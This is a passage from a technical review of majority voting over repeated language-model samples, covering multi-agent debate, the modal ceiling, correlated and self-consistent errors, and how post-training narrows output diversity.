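where μ is an error that everyone shares, uᵢ is the person's own bias, and vᵢⱼ is random noise in that one guess. Let τ² be the variance of the personal biases and σ² the variance of the noise. Averaging unlimited guesses from one person removes the noise and leaves an expected squared error of μ² + τ². Averaging one guess from each of T people leaves μ² + (τ² + σ²)/T. These are equal when

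T = 1 + σ²/τ²

In the casino contests, the variance of personal bias (τ²) was about twice the variance of the noise (σ²), so T is about 1.5. T equals the limit 1/ρ in the formula for the effective number of votes, because the correlation ρ between two guesses by one person is τ²/(τ² + σ²), here about two thirds.

Repeated sampling resembles the one-person case, with the model's bias under one prompt corresponding to the person's bias. Different models can also share errors, just as all the visitors shared μ. The two-to-one ratio is for guesses about objects in a container, and the ratio for a language model could be very different.

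Unlike a fixed model, people also change between guesses. Two guesses from the same casino visitor had a correlation above 0.8 when entered at the same time and about 0.5 when entered several weeks apart. Averaging reduced the squared error by 16–18% for simultaneous guesses and by about 30% for guesses more than five weeks apart. The visitors chose when to enter, so the delay may not account for all of this difference. Waiting has no effect on a language model if its weights, prompt and sampling settings stay the same.

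### Asking for a different kind of guess

In *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, Herzog and Hertwig (2009) changed the second guess by changing the instructions, which is closer to changing a prompt. They asked 101 students in Basel to date 40 historical events twice. About half simply made another estimate the second time. The others had to assume their first estimate was wrong, think of reasons why, decide whether it was too early or too late, and make a new estimate on that basis.

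| Added to the first guess | Reduction in error from averaging | Pairs on opposite sides of the true date |
|---|---|---|
| The same person's repeated guess | 0.3 percentage points | 7.9% |
| The same person's guess under the new instructions | 4.1 percentage points | 13.6% |
| Another person's first guess | 7.1 percentage points | 17.6% |

The new instructions helped because the two guesses fell on opposite sides of the truth more often, so their errors partly canceled when averaged. The second guesses were not reliably more accurate than the first. The average was still worse than the first guess for 12 of the 50 students who received the instructions.

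The two groups also had different incentives. The instructed students knew that only the better of their two guesses would count toward a prize, which made a bold second guess safer. Herzog and Hertwig therefore gave another 50 students the same incentive without the instructions, and averaging their two guesses improved accuracy by only 0.7 points.

A later dispute makes the result less certain. White and Antonakis reanalyzed the data in 2013 and found that students who were just told to guess again had repeated their first answer 20% of the time, compared with 1% under the new instructions. The advantage of the instructions disappeared when they used a measure of accuracy unaffected by these repeats. Herzog and Hertwig accepted in their reply, *The crowd within and the benefits of dialectical bootstrapping* (2013), that the advantage depends on the measure, but argued that reluctance to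 change an answer is a real part of how people guess and that a fair measure should include it.

The instructed students could see their first guesses, so their situation is closer to a follow-up prompt that includes the model's earlier answer than to a prompt ensemble. In a prompt ensemble, each member usually answers without seeing the others' responses.

### When copies of a model read one another's answers

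Social influence becomes possible in multi-agent debate. Several copies of a model first answer a question separately. Each copy then receives the others' answers and responds again, and after one or more rounds the program takes a vote. A vote before the first exchange is the same as self-consistency, so researchers can measure how much discussion adds to voting alone.

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) made this comparison in *Debate or Vote*, using five copies of each of two small models on seven benchmarks. The table shows the average accuracy when each copy received every other copy's answer.

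| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One response | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Vote after two rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Vote after three rounds | 71.1% | 67.9% |
| Vote after five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |

Voting produced the whole gain in accuracy, and debate then reduced it. For Qwen, the vote after three rounds of debate was less accurate than a single response. Debate helped on some benchmarks, though. On commonsense questions, two rounds raised Qwen's accuracy from 83.0% to 85.7%. When the copies had different roles, such as doctor and psychologist, two rounds raised accuracy on medical questions from 82.4% to 84.2%.

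To explain why debate adds so little, Choi and colleagues model a copy's beliefs as a count for each possible answer. The copy gives each answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of the total count. In each round, for every answer the copy receives, including its own, it adds one to that answer's count.

Suppose all five copies start with a count of 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one, so each is right with probability 60%. On average, three of the five answers will be right, which changes the counts to 6 and 4 and leaves the probability at 60%. If four are right, the probability rises to 70%, and if two are right, it falls to 50%. These changes balance out, so the expected probability stays at 60% however many rounds follow. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale.

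The vote can still get worse, because all the copies receive the same answers. Their chances of being right then rise or fall together, which makes their errors correlated. In this example, an average copy is as accurate after one round of debate as before, but the majority's accuracy falls from 68.3% to 66.7%.

The largest loss was on arithmetic, where the accuracy of Qwen's vote fell from 99% without debate to 76% after two rounds and 67% after three. A single response scored 81%, so correlation alone is unlikely to explain the drop. The copies may have abandoned right answers, but the vote's accuracy does not measure how many did.

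Choi and colleagues therefore tried a version of debate in which a copy that gave the right answer kept it in all later rounds. This requires knowing the right answers, so it is useful only as a diagnostic test. Preventing copies from dropping right answers made a large difference. After five rounds, Qwen's average accuracy was 82.9%, compared with 76.9% from voting without debate.

Even so, arithmetic accuracy reached only 94% in this version, below the 99% from a simple vote. This may be because debate also makes wrong answers converge, so the votes for them are no longer split as they were in the bakery example.

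Two practical versions used the majority's answer in place of the right one. In one, a copy kept its answer if it matched the majority in the previous round. In the other, a copy adopted the majority's answer with 30% probability. After five rounds, these versions averaged 75.2% and 75.8%, better than ordinary debate but slightly worse than voting without debate. Janis wanted to protect dissent from the majority, whereas these debates improved when the copies followed the majority more closely.

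## What does a vote converge to when every sample comes from one distribution?

As samples accumulate, a plurality vote settles on the modal answer, the most probable answer to that question under that prompt. A large enough vote is therefore almost always right if the modal answer is correct and almost always wrong otherwise. Self-consistency has this limit because it draws all its samples from one distribution.

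### Independence given the question and the prompt

Hu and colleagues object that all the samples come from p(y | q, w). These samples are still independent of one another, because the program draws each response separately. Someone who already knew the answer distribution would learn nothing about the second response by reading the first. Rolls of a loaded die are also independent, even though one face comes up more often than the others.

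*Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (Liu, 2026) bases its statistical model on the assumption that each question has its own probability of a correct response and that repeated calls on that question are independent. Independence can fail if the serving software reuses hidden state between calls, if the random number streams used for sampling are correlated, or if one call's output feeds into the next, as in multi-agent debate.

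The argument also holds if a program picks a prompt at random for each sample. The samples still come from one overall distribution, and the vote converges to that distribution's most probable answer, whether or not it is correct.

### The modal ceiling

For a fixed question and prompt, let p(a) be the probability that the model gives answer a, let a* be the most probable answer, and let γ be the margin by which p(a*) exceeds the probability of the runner-up. The number of possible answers is finite because responses have a maximum length.

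By the law of large numbers, each answer's share of the votes approaches its probability as the number of samples grows. Eventually every share is within γ/2 of its probability. From then on, a* has more than p(a*) − γ/2 of the votes and every other answer has less than that, so the vote returns a*.

The vote's accuracy on this question therefore tends to 1 if a* is correct and to 0 if it is wrong. Averaged over a benchmark, the accuracy tends to the share of questions whose modal answer is correct. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) calls this share, which does not depend on the number of samples, the modal ceiling. The proof assumes a single most probable answer. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) shows that if the correct answer and one wrong answer tie as the most probable, the probability that the correct one leads the vote tends to one half.

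*Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) gives a bound for a finite number of votes, and Aksu derives the same one. It compares a* with one rival at a time. A sample adds one to the lead of a* if it gives a*, subtracts one if it gives the rival, and otherwise leaves the lead unchanged, so the lead grows by at least γ per sample on average. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far a sum of such terms is likely to fall below its mean. After n samples, the lead is zero or negative with probability at most exp(−nγ²/2). With M possible answers there are M − 1 rivals, which gives

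P(the vote does not return a*) ≤ (M − 1) × exp(−nγ²/2)

The bound shrinks exponentially with the number of samples, but at a rate proportional to the square of the margin, so halving the margin means about four times as many samples are needed to reach the same bound.

*Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (Li and Long, 2026) gives a sharper version in which the rate depends on the probabilities of the top two answers as well as the gap between them. By its formula, a vote settles about three times faster when those probabilities are 0.15 and 0.05 than when they are 0.35 and 0.25. The gap is 0.10 in both cases, but fewer samples go to the top two answers in the first case, so the lead fluctuates less.

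### Two questions with the same chance of a correct sample

Suppose a model answers each of two questions correctly with probability 0.35. On the first question, its errors are spread over three wrong answers with probabilities of 0.25, 0.20 and 0.20. On the second, it gives one wrong answer with probability 0.40 and another with probability 0.25. If ties are broken at random, voting gives the following results.

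| Samples | Coverage on either question | Vote, errors scattered | Vote, one wrong answer ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 35% | 35% |
| 5 | 88% | 42% | 35% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 89% | 28% |
| 400 | over 99.9% | over 99% | 12% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 3% |

On the question with scattered errors, nearly two thirds of the samples are wrong, but the vote still converges to the correct answer because no single wrong answer is as common. Convergence is slow because the margin is only 0.10, and it takes about 320 samples for the vote to be right 99% of the time. The Hoeffding bound gives about 1,140, which is far too high to use for planning.

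On the question where a wrong answer is most likely, the first few extra votes barely change how often the vote is correct. They mostly keep the least likely answer from winning, which helps both of the others. With more votes, the wrong answer, at 0.40, beats the correct one, at 0.35, more and more often. Coverage, the probability that at least one sample is correct, keeps rising and reaches 1 − 0.65¹⁰, or 98.7%, at ten samples. A perfect checker with ten samples would therefore almost always succeed on a question that a large vote almost always gets wrong.

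A log that records only whether each response was right would look the same for both questions. *Which Answers Agree?* (Gui, Chen and Shen, 2026) gives a more extreme example, in which a program draws 9 of 20 stored responses at random and takes a vote. Eight of the 20 are correct. The vote is right 20.5% of the time if the 12 wrong responses all agree, and 97.8% of the time if they all differ from one another.

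### When more votes lower the score

Self-consistency does not always become more accurate as the number of samples, N, grows, even on average over a whole benchmark. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says that accuracy "improves monotonically with N", which is a common description and often a fair one.

Suppose a model taking a test of yes-or-no questions is right 90% of the time on six tenths of them and 45% of the time on the rest.

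| Votes | 1 | 3 | 5 | 11 | 101 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 72% | 75% | 76% | 75% | 66% | 60% |

Accuracy rises at first because a few votes correct most errors on the easier questions. It then falls because the model is only slightly worse than chance on the harder questions, so the wrong answer needs many votes to win reliably. In the limit, the vote is less accurate than a single response. The term "ceiling" is therefore slightly misleading, since a small vote can be more accurate than the limit a large vote approaches.

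*When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which GPT-3.5's voting accuracy on multiple-choice physics questions rose and then fell as the number of calls grew. Such reversals seem uncommon. *Best-of-∞* (Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada, 2025) reports that accuracy generally increases with the number of votes, with a few exceptions. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, going from 10 to 100 votes raised accuracy on all four of the paper's test sets.

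Voting can raise average accuracy while lowering accuracy on most questions. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) compared a vote over 64 responses with a single response on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, using two small models with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy, one response | 34.2% | 27.3% |
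| Average accuracy, 64 votes | 36.9% | 31.3% |
| Questions on which voting lowered accuracy | 56.6% | 65.7% |
| Largest loss on one question | 47 points | 46 points |
| Largest gain on one question | 66 points | 70 points |

The averages rose because the gains were larger than the losses, and the modal ceiling explains why. If the modal answer is wrong, the correct answer has a probability below one half, so voting can lower accuracy on that question by at most 50 points. If the modal answer is correct, voting raises accuracy from that answer's probability toward 100%. With four options, that probability can be as low as just above one quarter, so the gain can approach 75 points. The largest losses and gains that Bahuguna found are close to these limits.

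### Difficulty, dependence and concentration

Earlier sections described how correlated errors reduce the effective number of votes. Researchers who measure the correlation between a model's repeated samples often get a high figure, and it is tempting to conclude that the samples depend on one another. Bay and Yearick separate three quantities that this reading confuses:

- variation in difficulty, meaning how much the chance of a correct sample differs from question to question
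- dependence between samples on one question
- concentration of the answer distribution, meaning how the probability is divided among the possible answers

Variation in question difficulty is enough to make the correctness of two samples highly correlated in data pooled over many questions. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on half the questions and 10% of the time on the other half, and its samples on any given question are independent. Suppose also that it answers a randomly chosen question twice. If the first answer is right, the question is probably easy, and the second is right with probability 0.82. If the first is wrong, the second is right with probability only 0.18. The correlation is the difference between these two probabilities, 0.64.

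Among the easy questions alone, the second sample is right 90% of the time whether or not the first was right, so the correlation is zero. It is also zero among the hard questions. Pooling the two groups creates the correlation because a question is more likely to be easy if the first sample was right, which makes the second more likely to be right too.

In general, if ρ_b is the part of the correlation that comes from differences in difficulty and ρ_w is the dependence between samples on one question, the pooled correlation is

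ρ = ρ_b + (1 − ρ_b) × ρ_w

With independent draws ρ_w is zero and the pooled correlation equals ρ_b.

A high pooled correlation does affect measurement. If ρ is 0.5, a researcher learns no more about the model's average accuracy from any number of samples per question than from two independent ones, so the remedy is to test more questions. Bay and Yearick calculate that treating 256 samples per question as independent would make the reported margin of error about eleven times too narrow.

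The pooled correlation also partly limits how much voting can change accuracy, because it reflects how much randomness is left within each question. Liu shows that for yes-or-no questions, the accuracy of a vote of three differs from that of a single response by at most half the rate at which two responses disagree in correctness. When Qwen2.5-7B judged whether a sentence answers a question, at a temperature of 0.2, two responses disagreed on only about 0.6% of the examples, so a vote of three could change accuracy by at most about 0.3 percentage points. Llama 3.1-8B's responses varied more when it judged whether two questions were duplicates. Raising its temperature from 0.2 to 2.0 made single responses less accurate, but a vote of five went from lowering accuracy by 0.06 points to raising it by 2.57.

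But the correlation does not determine which answer the vote converges to. The two questions whose correct answer has probability 0.35 show this, since they have the same distribution of right and wrong samples and differ only in how the wrong answers are divided. We also cannot tell from the correlation why a question is hard. The model may lack the knowledge to answer it under any prompt, or this particular prompt may lead it toward the wrong answer. A better prompt could help only in the second case.

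### The gap between coverage and voting in two sets of logs

Bay and Yearick tested these distinctions on two public collections of stored responses. The first, which Bradley Brown and colleagues released in 2024, has up to 10,000 responses per question from Meta's Llama-3 models. The second, from Edward Beeching and colleagues at Hugging Face, has five separate runs of Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. Each run has 256 responses to each of the 500 questions in MATH-500.

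| | Llama-3-8B, GSM8K | Llama-3-70B, GSM8K | Llama-3.2-1B, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples per question | 10,000 | 10,000 | 256 |
| Accuracy of one sample | 0.77 | 0.93 | about 0.27 |
| Coverage | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Accuracy of the vote | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.45 |
| Pooled correlation | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.40 |

For Llama-3-8B on GSM8K, the correct answer appeared at least once among the samples for essentially every question, but the vote failed to select it on 13% of questions. The 70-billion-parameter model's vote failed on only 3%, although its pooled correlation was almost as high. The uncertainty intervals for the two correlations overlap widely (0.40 to 0.54 for the smaller model, 0.24 to 0.54 for the larger). In this comparison, the correlation is a poor guide to how often the vote fails to select a correct answer that was sampled.

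Coverage on GSM8K may overstate how many problems a model can solve, because in 10,000 attempts it can reach the right number by luck or faulty reasoning, and coverage counts that as a success. Vendrow and colleagues also found faulty questions in GSM8K. When the official answer is wrong, a good model's most common answer counts as an error, while a rare slip that matches the official answer counts toward coverage. Some of the gap between coverage and majority-vote accuracy may therefore come from the test.

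The MATH-500 logs allow a direct check of independence. If samples within a run depended on one another, a question's success rate would vary between the five runs by more than chance allows. Bay and Yearick estimate the within-question correlation at about 0.0007, with a 95% interval from 0.0005 to 0.0009. By the formula for the effective number of votes, 256 samples on one question are then worth about 217 independent ones. Using the pooled correlation of 0.40 instead gives about 2.5, which describes how much the samples add to an estimate of the model's average accuracy, while 217 describes repeated draws on a given question.

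The samples were thus almost perfectly independent, but the vote still stopped improving. Its accuracy reached roughly 45% by about 64 samples per question and changed little after that, while coverage kept rising to 88%. So on 43% of the questions, the model produced the correct answer at least once but the vote returned a different one.

Bay and Yearick describe the answers as sharply concentrated because the median question had an effective number of answers of only about 13 among its 256 samples. They compute this number as 1/Σₐ p(a)², which equals 13 if thirteen answers are equally probable. When it is 13, no answer can have a probability above 1/√13, or about 28%. On a typical question, then, even the winning answer came from a minority of the samples, so the model did not keep repeating one mistake.

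This scatter often helped the vote. The model was right more than half the time on only 20% of the questions, but its most common answer was correct on 45%. On the 25% that make up the difference, the correct answer won with a minority of the votes, as in the question with scattered errors.

The scatter also casts doubt on their advice to stop sampling for a vote at around the effective number of answers. The question with a wrong answer at 0.40 and the correct one at 0.35 has an effective number of about 2.9, yet a vote over 100 samples still picks the correct answer 28% of the time. How soon a vote settles depends mainly on the margin between the two leading answers. Average accuracy can level off much sooner than individual votes do, because most questions are less close and gains on some cancel losses on others.

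### Newer models

The Llama models in these logs are small or old by current standards, and both tests are now easy for strong models. The argument about the modal answer applies to any model, but the gap between coverage and voting has to be measured again for each one.

Li and Long took nine samples per question on MATH-500 from OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini. A wrong answer won the vote on 28.4% of the questions, and on most of these, no sample contained the correct answer. On 6.6% of the questions, the correct answer appeared but lost the vote, so a perfect checker could have raised accuracy by only about 6.6 percentage points. The figures for Qwen2.5-7B were nearly the same. Li and Long cut responses off at 1,024 tokens, which may have lowered the number of correct answers from both models. These figures are not directly comparable with those for Llama-3.2-1B, because nine samples reveal far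 less of the distribution than the 256 taken from that model.

Komiyama and colleagues estimated the limit of the vote from at least 80 responses per question. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition for high school students, GPT-OSS-20B had a limit of 90.0%. Its vote over five samples was right 85.4% of the time, and at least one of the five was right 91.0% of the time, so a better way of choosing among five samples could beat the limit by at most one percentage point. Nvidia's smaller Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 had a limit of 73.0%.

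Accuracy also levels off in more recent reasoning models. Gui and colleagues analyzed 80 stored responses to each of 3,600 questions from SuperGPQA, a test covering 285 graduate disciplines. The responses came from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and three settings of GPT-OSS-20B. Going from 9 votes to 17 raised accuracy by 0.19 to 0.56 percentage points. Qwen's accuracy with 9 votes was 65.95%, so it still got about a third of the questions wrong after the extra votes.

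### Slips and systematic errors

Voting over repeated samples removes slips, which are mistakes a model makes in some responses but not in most. In the bakery example, more samples will outvote the multiplication error if it is less common than the correct answer. Slips can account for a large share of a weak model's errors. Voting raised Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy on MATH-500 from about 27% to 45% without any change to the model or prompt.

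Voting cannot remove a mistake that produces the most common answer. If the model skipped the halving in the bakery problem more often than it reached the correct answer of 9, the vote would converge to 18, and the fortieth sample would be as likely to contain the error as the first.

The votes alone do not show whether the winning answer is correct. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) proves that the winner's share of the votes converges to the probability of the modal answer, whether or not that answer is correct. On the two questions where the correct answer has probability 0.35, the winner's share converges to 35% where the vote is right and 40% where it is wrong, so agreement is slightly higher on the wrong result. With few samples, the winner's share also overstates the modal answer's probability on average, because an answer is more likely to win when it happens to be drawn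 more often than its probability predicts.

High agreement could still be a useful sign if strong majorities were usually right. Bahuguna tested this on GPQA Diamond with a rule that took eight samples, accepted their most common answer if at least three quarters agreed, and otherwise voted over 64. Qwen2.5-7B scored 36.8% with this rule and 36.9% when it always used 64 votes. The rule used only about 40 samples per question, but it did not avoid the questions on which voting does harm. Even on the questions with the highest agreement, Qwen's most common answer was correct only 52.5% of the time. Llama-3-8B's was correct 28.6% of the time, less often than on the questions where its samples agreed least. These are small models and the test is very hard for them, so agreement may be more informative where a model is usually right.

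Stopping early can greatly reduce the number of samples a vote needs. Komiyama and colleagues stopped sampling once the leading answer was sufficiently certain to be the modal one. For GPT-OSS-20B on MATH-500, an average of about 3 samples matched the accuracy of a fixed 10, and an average of about 10 matched a fixed 100. The vote reaches the same limit with fewer samples, so a question whose modal answer is wrong still gets that wrong answer.

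## How often do one model's samples make the same mistake?

A vote fails when a wrong answer gets more votes than the correct one, so its accuracy depends on how often a model's wrong answers match. Researchers have measured this for several models. Longer reasoning makes errors rarer but more alike, and post-training usually narrows a model's range of responses.

### The collision index

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measures the overlap with a collision index. This is the probability that two wrong answers, picked at random from a model's responses to one question, are the same. If n samples are wrong and nₐ of them give the wrong answer a, the index is

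C = Σₐ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

Suppose a model answers the bakery question eight times and gets the correct answer, 9, three times. Whether 9 wins the vote then depends on how the five wrong answers are distributed.

| Wrong answers | Collision index | Result of the vote |
|---|---|---|
| 18, 18, 8, 8, 33 | (2 + 2)/20 = 0.2 | 9 (correct) |
| 18, 18, 18, 18, 33 | 12/20 = 0.6 | 18 (wrong) |

Althoubi used the index to measure how reasoning affects a model's errors. Comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary one doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the two usually also differ in size and training. Althoubi tested two Qwen3 models, which have a thinking mode that users can turn on or off without changing the weights. The models wrote about 6,300 tokens per question with thinking on. They still wrote about 1,400 with it off, so those replies probably contained some working.

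The comparison comes from a study of eight models on five benchmarks, with 74,944 samples in total. Each model answered every question eight times at a temperature of 0.6. AIME and AMC are mathematics competitions, and MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice test with ten options per question.

| Collision index | 8B, thinking off | 8B, thinking on | 32B, thinking off | 32B, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
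| MATH-500 | 0.379 | 0.509 | 0.297 | 0.487 |
| AIME | 0.141 | 0.263 | 0.096 | 0.193 |
| AMC | 0.218 | 0.253 | 0.163 | 0.594 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.650 | 0.771 | 0.609 | 0.744 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.601 | 0.748 | 0.590 | 0.771 |

The index rose in all ten comparisons. It was higher on the two multiple-choice tests in both modes, because each question has only a few wrong options.

The index can be computed only for questions with at least two wrong samples, and thinking leaves fewer of these. The questions the model still gets wrong may be a different, harder set, so Althoubi repeated the comparison on questions where both modes produced at least two wrong answers. One of the ten comparisons had too few such questions, and the index rose in the other nine, by nearly as much as before. In six of those nine, the uncertainty range included no change, so the main evidence is that all nine moved in the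 same direction. Both models also belong to one family.

One plausible explanation is that longer reasoning lets a model catch its slips, which tend to produce scattered answers. The remaining errors would then be mostly misunderstandings, which lead many samples to the same wrong answer. Althoubi's experiment does not test this explanation.

### Why voting still helped

Voting should help less when wrong answers agree more often. The raw gains from voting on MATH-500 seem to confirm this, but they also depend on accuracy, because a model that is right 95% of the time has little left to gain. Althoubi therefore divided each gain by the headroom, the share of questions a single sample gets wrong.

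| MATH-500 | One sample | Eight votes | Gain in points | Share of headroom captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, thinking off | 84.4% | 89.4% | 5.0 | 32% |
| 8B, thinking on | 94.8% | 96.4% | 1.6 | 31% |
| 32B, thinking off | 85.4% | 89.8% | 4.4 | 30% |
| 32B, thinking on | 95.8% | 97.0% | 1.2 | 29% |

Measured this way, voting was about equally useful in both modes. Across all eight models, voting captured an average of 25% of the headroom on MATH-500 for both the four reasoning models and the four others. On the other four benchmarks together, it captured more for the reasoning models (16%) than for the others (9%).

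Althoubi attributes this to two opposing effects of thinking. The distribution of wrong answers matters mainly when fewer than half the samples are correct. On such questions, thinking made wrong answers agree more, which is dangerous, but it also made these questions less common. Averaged over the ten comparisons, they fell from 36.9% of all questions to 13.6%.

These percentages include questions with no correct sample, where a vote can't choose the correct answer. On questions with one to three correct samples out of eight, the 8B model's vote chose the correct answer 13.0% of the time with thinking off and 6.7% with it on. For the 32B model, the figures were 20.1% and 14.9%. Errors that were more similar with thinking on would produce this pattern, but so few questions had one to three correct samples with thinking on that the difference could be due to chance.

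### Harm to most questions, gain in total

As described earlier, taking 64 votes made Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B less accurate on most GPQA Diamond questions but raised their total accuracy. Accuracy on a single question means the probability, before sampling, that the result will be correct, so it can fall without a right answer turning into a wrong one.

Suppose a test has three questions. Voting lowers the chance of a correct answer from 20% to 2% on two of them and raises it from 45% to 95% on the third. The expected score rises from 28% to 33%, even though voting lowers accuracy on most of the questions. A single response would usually have been wrong on those two questions anyway.

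Knowing in advance which questions to vote on would still be useful. Bahuguna estimates that choosing the best number of votes for each question would raise Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy by 10 to 12 points over a single response. Agreement among the samples did not identify those questions, so Bahuguna examined how confident the model was when it wrote the letter of its chosen option. Even when a sample's answer differed from the most common one, the model was almost certain of it, with typical odds of at least 780 million to one for the chosen letter over the next best.

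Bahuguna infers that the reasoning has already settled the answer by the time the model writes the answer letter. The model's confidence in that letter did not distinguish correct from incorrect samples of the same question. Althoubi also tried seven ways of weighting votes by confidence, on eight models and five benchmarks. None of the 280 combinations was significantly better than a plain vote.

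### A stable preference for one wrong answer

Samples may agree on a wrong answer because each is independently likely to make the same tempting mistake. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of the agreement this explains. It used data published by Kaihua Ding, in which GPT-4.1 models answered questions in batches of 50 samples.

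For each batch whose vote was wrong, Zhang and colleagues used the other batches on the same question to estimate how often the model gave each answer. They simulated many batches of 50 independent draws with those probabilities and kept the batches whose vote was also wrong. If the winning answer averaged 60% of the votes in the real batches and 45% in the simulated ones, a fixed preference would account for 75% of the agreement.

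The actual figures were 81–93% on GPQA Diamond and 59–78% on AIME. The unexplained agreement may come from differences between batches, since 53 people collected the data and each wrote their own prompts. A simulation that let the preference vary from batch to batch more than accounted for the unexplained agreement on AIME.

Zhang and colleagues then collected new samples from five open models, using the same procedure throughout and drawing four batches of 32 samples per question. A fixed preference now reproduced essentially all the agreement, for every model on both benchmarks. This fits Bay and Yearick's finding that samples on one question are almost perfectly independent. We cannot tell from this comparison whether the varied prompts had shifted the GPT-4.1 models' preferences, because the two data sets also differ in their models.

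### Errors repeated in every sample

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied the extreme case, in which every sample repeats the same mistake. They took a model's greedy answer to a question and drew 15 more samples at a temperature of 0.5. If the greedy answer was wrong and all 15 samples had the same meaning as it, they called it a self-consistent error. This test is strict, because a wrong answer needs a probability of about 95% in each sample to have an even chance of appearing in all 15.

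Among Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, the larger ones made far fewer inconsistent errors on science and trivia questions, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. As models improve, voting may therefore be unable to correct a larger share of their errors.

Methods that use disagreement among samples to detect errors also do poorly on these errors. One such method groups a model's samples by meaning and measures how widely they spread across the groups. For Llama-3.1-8B on science questions, it scored 0.88 at separating inconsistent errors from correct answers, but only 0.46 for self-consistent errors, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But another model often doesn't make the same mistake. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error.

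Much stronger models also repeat their errors. Bahuguna cites an experiment in which GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered about nine in ten financial questions correctly. When the researchers reworded the questions without changing their meaning, 60% of the errors were at least 80% consistent across the wordings.

Tan and colleagues do not know what causes self-consistent errors. They suggest that models may learn common misconceptions from their training data or acquire biases during later training.

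### What later training does to the distribution

Developers first train a "base" model to predict text, then train it further in a stage called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example responses. In preference training, it learns to favor the better of two responses. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, it attempts questions whose answers a program can check, and training makes successful responses more probable. Each method can sharpen the distribution by moving probability toward a smaller set of responses.

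In *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) sampled small Qwen2.5 models 256 times per question before and after reinforcement learning. The smaller model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 62.6% to 74.8%. The entropy of its outputs, a measure of their spread, fell consistently across difficulty levels.

Training helped most on questions that the base model already answered correctly fairly often. Of the questions it answered correctly in 65 to 128 of the 256 samples, 83% rose above 128 correct samples after training. Since a correct answer can win a vote without a majority, voting over the base model's samples would probably have solved many of these questions. On such questions, training gives a single response some of the benefit of voting.

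Kim and colleagues attribute the small gains on hard questions to how the training works. It compares the model's correct responses to a question with its incorrect ones, so a question has no influence if every response is wrong. With eight responses per question, for example, this happens 94% of the time when the model succeeds on 2 attempts in 256, but only 2% of the time when it succeeds on 96 in 256. Easier questions therefore determine most of the changes to the model, which can make rare correct answers to hard questions even rarer.

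About 17% of the questions with one to four correct samples before training had none afterward. Some of these losses may be due to chance, since a model with a true success rate of 1 in 256 on a question has a 37% probability of failing all 256 attempts. But *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a similar trade-off in a small experiment with Qwen3-14B. Reinforcement learning raised single-response accuracy by 2.1 points but lowered coverage with 64 samples from 66.7% to 63.3%.

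This loss of coverage may be avoidable. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) attributes it to repeated training on questions the model can already solve. When the researchers updated the model only on questions they had not seen it solve, coverage with 256 samples rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. By contrast, *JURY-RL* (2026) found in experiments with a small Qwen3 model that rewarding the model for matching its own majority vote quickly reduced its answers to a single dominant one.

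In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed the open model Olmo 3 through each stage of its training. They compared three versions with 7 billion parameters, called Think, Instruct and RL-Zero. Think learned from the written reasoning of two other models. Instruct started from Think's first stage and learned from a wider range of sources. RL-Zero went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The researchers measured how much 16 responses to the same prompt differed in meaning, averaged over 15 tasks.

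| Change, as a share of the base model's diversity | Think | Instruct | RL-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | −62% | −38% | not used |
| From preference training | −4% | −23% | not used |
| From reinforcement learning | +4% | −5% | −7% |
| Diversity retained | 38% | 34% | 93% |

Think lost most of its diversity by imitating two models, while reinforcement learning alone, in RL-Zero, removed little. Reinforcement learning and preference training are therefore not always the main causes of lost diversity. RL-Zero was much less accurate, though, scoring 50–61% on GSM8K compared with Think's 93%.

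Voting over 16 samples improved the base model's GSM8K accuracy by 24% and Think's by only 0.4%. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to Think's nearly identical correct answers, but the base model also started at 56% accuracy and so had far more errors to correct. Algebra questions allow a fairer comparison, because one version of RL-Zero and Think with its reasoning turned off were both about 49% accurate. Voting improved RL-Zero's accuracy by 15% and Think's by 7%. RL-Zero's correct responses were also twice as diverse, but a vote counts all correct responses as the same answer, so their diversity can matter only as a sign of something else, such as more scattered mistakes.

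Turning off Think's reasoning did not restore the diversity of its responses, which Karouzos and colleagues measured by comparing the meaning of all responses, right and wrong. But they concluded that on mathematics, Think's wrong answers were more varied without its reasoning. This agrees with Althoubi's finding that Qwen3's wrong answers were more scattered with thinking off.

### Does a higher temperature help?

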